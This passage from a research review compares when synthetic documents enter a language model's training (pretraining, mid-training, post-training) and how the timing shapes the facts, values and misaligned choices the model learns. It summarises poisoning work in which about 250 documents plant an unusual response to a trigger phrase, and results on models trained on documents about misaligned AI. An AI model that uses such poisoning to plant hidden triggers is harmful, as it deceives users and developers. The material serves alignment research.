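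The two late versions do contain equal amounts of the documents. Concentrating them in the last billion tokens worked better than scattering them through mid-training, by 5 points before post-training and 9 points after it. But the comparison changed both timing and density, because the documents made up half the tokens when concentrated and 1% when scattered. Each condition had only one training run, and the published error bars cover differences between prompts but not between runs.

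The result for documents about misaligned AI is the most troubling for anyone who relies on late injection. After post-training, the models that had seen these documents late made misaligned choices about 10 points more often than the control, while the model that had seen them throughout made them 8 points less often. A researcher who used mid-training to predict the effect of such documents in pretraining would have got the direction wrong. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to suppress. They could not explain why the full-length model's misaligned choices had already dropped sharply at the start of mid-training, even though the share of documents about misaligned AI stayed the same. The difference in the amount of documents affects this comparison too, and a run with 0.5 billion document tokens spread throughout would show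 how much.

Tice and colleagues found a similar pattern on another 1,503 questions for which they had not generated any documents, so the models had learned more than the particular scenarios. But the effect may still be narrow, since post-training removed most of the differences between the models on a personality test. Post-training did not include RL, and its safety data mostly concerned misuse by people, not the behaviour of AI systems, so it did not reinforce or oppose the documents very directly.

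### Starting safety data partway through

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when safety data was added to pretraining. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, and introduced the safety data at the beginning, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Before that point, they trained each model only on text rated as safe. After it, they added harmful documents that another model had rewritten to explain the danger, and harmful requests paired with refusals. They then gave every model the same instruction tuning and, finally, some training on school mathematics to test whether its safety would survive.

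With ordinary sampling, the base models and the instruction-tuned models were safest when the stream had started at 20% or 60%. The paper is inconsistent about the models trained on mathematics. Its abstract lists starts between 20% and 60% as best, while the caption to the relevant chart gives 0% or 20%. With a sampling method that drops continuations the model itself marks as potentially unsafe, the earliest start was best.

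A later start also means less safety data, so timing and amount are mixed together here as well. But when a start at 20% beat a start at 0%, the better model won despite having seen less safety data, so the amount cannot explain its advantage. In every condition with safety data, the stream continued to the end of the run, so the experiment compares late starts with early ones and does not show whether the effects of early safety data would last without reinforcement. The best starting point also depended on how Sam and colleagues sampled from the model, which is a reason to use more than one kind of test in any timing experiment.

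### The number of documents and the size of the model

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that teaching at least one narrow behaviour to a larger model doesn't take proportionally more documents. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with about 20 tokens per parameter, and inserted documents that taught an unusual response to a particular phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training tokens. If larger models did need proportionally more documents, small injection experiments would underestimate the amount for a production run by orders of magnitude.

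When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on datasets with different amounts of ordinary data, success again depended mainly on the number of relevant examples, not their share of the data. The fine-tuning experiment taught a different behaviour, so it does not compare the two stages directly, but it is evidence that the same pattern holds in both.

These results seem to conflict with Hubble, where more ordinary text weakened the memory of inserted documents. Model size may explain part of the difference, because larger models learn from fewer examples and the models in Souly and colleagues' main comparison grew along with the data. It can't explain all of it, since they also halved and doubled the data for their two smallest models and saw similar success. The content probably matters too. If a phrase hardly ever appears in ordinary text, little in later training would change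 the model's response to it. But a false claim about baking or a set of values has to compete with a great deal of related text, as in the experiments on mixture share. It is therefore doubtful that a constant number of documents would be enough for claims and values.

### The tests side by side

| Test | Model size | Pretraining and mid-training tokens | When the model saw the documents | Later post-training | Outcome |
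|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bordt and Pawelczyk | 179 million to 2.7 billion | 210 billion | Mostly throughout, with one set early only | None | Invented facts partly learned, early test answers mostly forgotten |
| Wei and colleagues, timing runs | 1 billion | 100 billion | One half or one quarter of the run | None | First-quarter texts forgotten, last-quarter texts remembered best |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 550 billion, plus 1 billion in the latest condition | Throughout, mid-training, or the final billion tokens | Supervised fine-tuning and preference training | Late documents strongest before post-training, order changed after it |
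| Sam and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 600 billion | From 0%, 20% or 60% to the end | Instruction tuning, then mathematics | Best start depended on the test and the sampling method |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | 600 million to 13 billion | 6 to 260 billion | At random throughout | None | About 250 documents enough at every size |

Only two of the five tests followed pretraining with post-training, and neither included RL. None trained a finished assistant on the same documents for comparison. Nutter and colleagues made that comparison for mid-training with Qwen3-14B, but they started from a model that another developer had already pretrained. Existing tests therefore cover the range from early to late pretraining and the range from mid-training to a finished assistant, but no single experiment covers both ranges.

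### A design for the missing experiment

A direct test would give the same documents, the same number of times, to models at different points in development. For facts, most of this test would fit into one pretraining run per model size. A researcher could write 10,000 documents of 500 tokens for each of 400 false or invented claims, and randomly assign the claims to five groups of 80.

| Group | When the model sees the documents |
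|---|---|
| Early | In one block, after about 10% of pretraining |
| Spread | Evenly through pretraining |
| Late | In one block, near the end of pretraining and before the learning rate falls |
| Mid-training | In one block, during mid-training |
| Held back | Only after post-training, in a copy of the finished model |

The three blocks before and during mid-training should cover the same number of tokens, so that the documents are equally dense in each. With a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the early and late blocks would also have the same learning rate, so a difference between them would come from their position. The late and mid-training blocks are close together but differ in learning rate and surrounding data, so comparing them would show the effect of the mid-training recipe. All the groups except the last would then go through the same full post-training, including RL.

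The researcher first tests the finished model on the held-back claims, before it has seen their documents, to get a baseline. The researcher then trains a copy on those documents with the replay data and learning rate from the mid-training block, so that the main difference is the model's starting point. Another copy could be trained with the usual settings for synthetic document fine-tuning, to show how much the results depend on the settings.

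This design relies on the claims not interfering with each other. Researchers could test for interference beforehand with short runs like those of Bordt and Pawelczyk, and the claims should be about unrelated subjects. Reality drift is a particular risk, because 320 sets of false documents could make a model more likely to accept false claims in general. A second pretraining run without these documents would show the size of this effect.

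Testing values would require separate runs for the control, early, spread and mid-training conditions, because one assistant cannot both have a value and lack it. The runs can share their training until the documents first appear, so together they would take about as much compute as three complete runs. Injecting the documents after post-training needs only a copy of the finished control model.

One pretraining run would cost about $1,200 at 1 billion parameters and $60,000 at 7 billion, assuming Tice and colleagues' speed and price and the same ratio of tokens to parameters as in the 32-billion-parameter example. Many research groups could afford these two sizes, even with several random seeds. At 32 billion, the value experiment alone would cost nearly $4 million before post-training, so it would probably depend on a developer including the documents in a run it had already planned. The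 researcher should test both a fixed number of documents and a fixed share of the tokens at each size, since it isn't known which one keeps the effect constant for claims and values.

### Results that would confirm or refute transfer

Let Δ_late be the effect of the documents when a finished model trains on them, and Δ_t their effect when the model sees them at an earlier point t and then goes through post-training. Both are differences from the control on the same test. The transfer ratio is

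R_t = Δ_t / Δ_late

A ratio of 1 means that results from training the finished model exactly predict results from the earlier stage. In Nutter and colleagues' mid-training experiment, the ratio was about 1 for belief in the invented company and its assistant, and about 0.46 for behaviour (17 points divided by 37). Because results can transfer for one measure but not another in the same experiment, researchers should calculate the ratio separately for recall, use of the claim in new tasks, behaviour and side effects.

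The researcher should also decide in advance how close to 1 is close enough, so that the possible results have fairly clear meanings. A range of 0.8 to 1.25 would be reasonable for most purposes.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| R within the range at every point and every model size | Results from finished models hold for mid-training and pretraining |
| R within the range for mid-training but near 0 for the early block | They hold for mid-training, but later pretraining erases early documents |
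| R stable across sizes but well below 1 | They give the right direction, and a correction factor could give the size |
| R changes steadily with model size | Small experiments cannot predict production runs without a scaling law |
| R negative | They give the wrong direction, and transfer fails |

Testing the model before post-training would help explain a low ratio. If the effect of the early block is gone by the end of mid-training, the model lost it during pretraining. If the effect is strong at that point but weak in the finished assistant, post-training weakened it.

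Many researchers use finished models only to choose between sets of documents, and the ranking of those sets matters more to them than the ratio R. The experiment would give each claim a belief score, so the researcher could rewrite the documents for some claims in several styles and compare the scores. If the style that works best after post-training also works best in the early, spread and mid-training groups, injecting after post-training remains useful for choosing documents even where R is far from 1. If the ranking changes, a developer who chose documents that way could put the less effective set into a run that costs over a million dollars.
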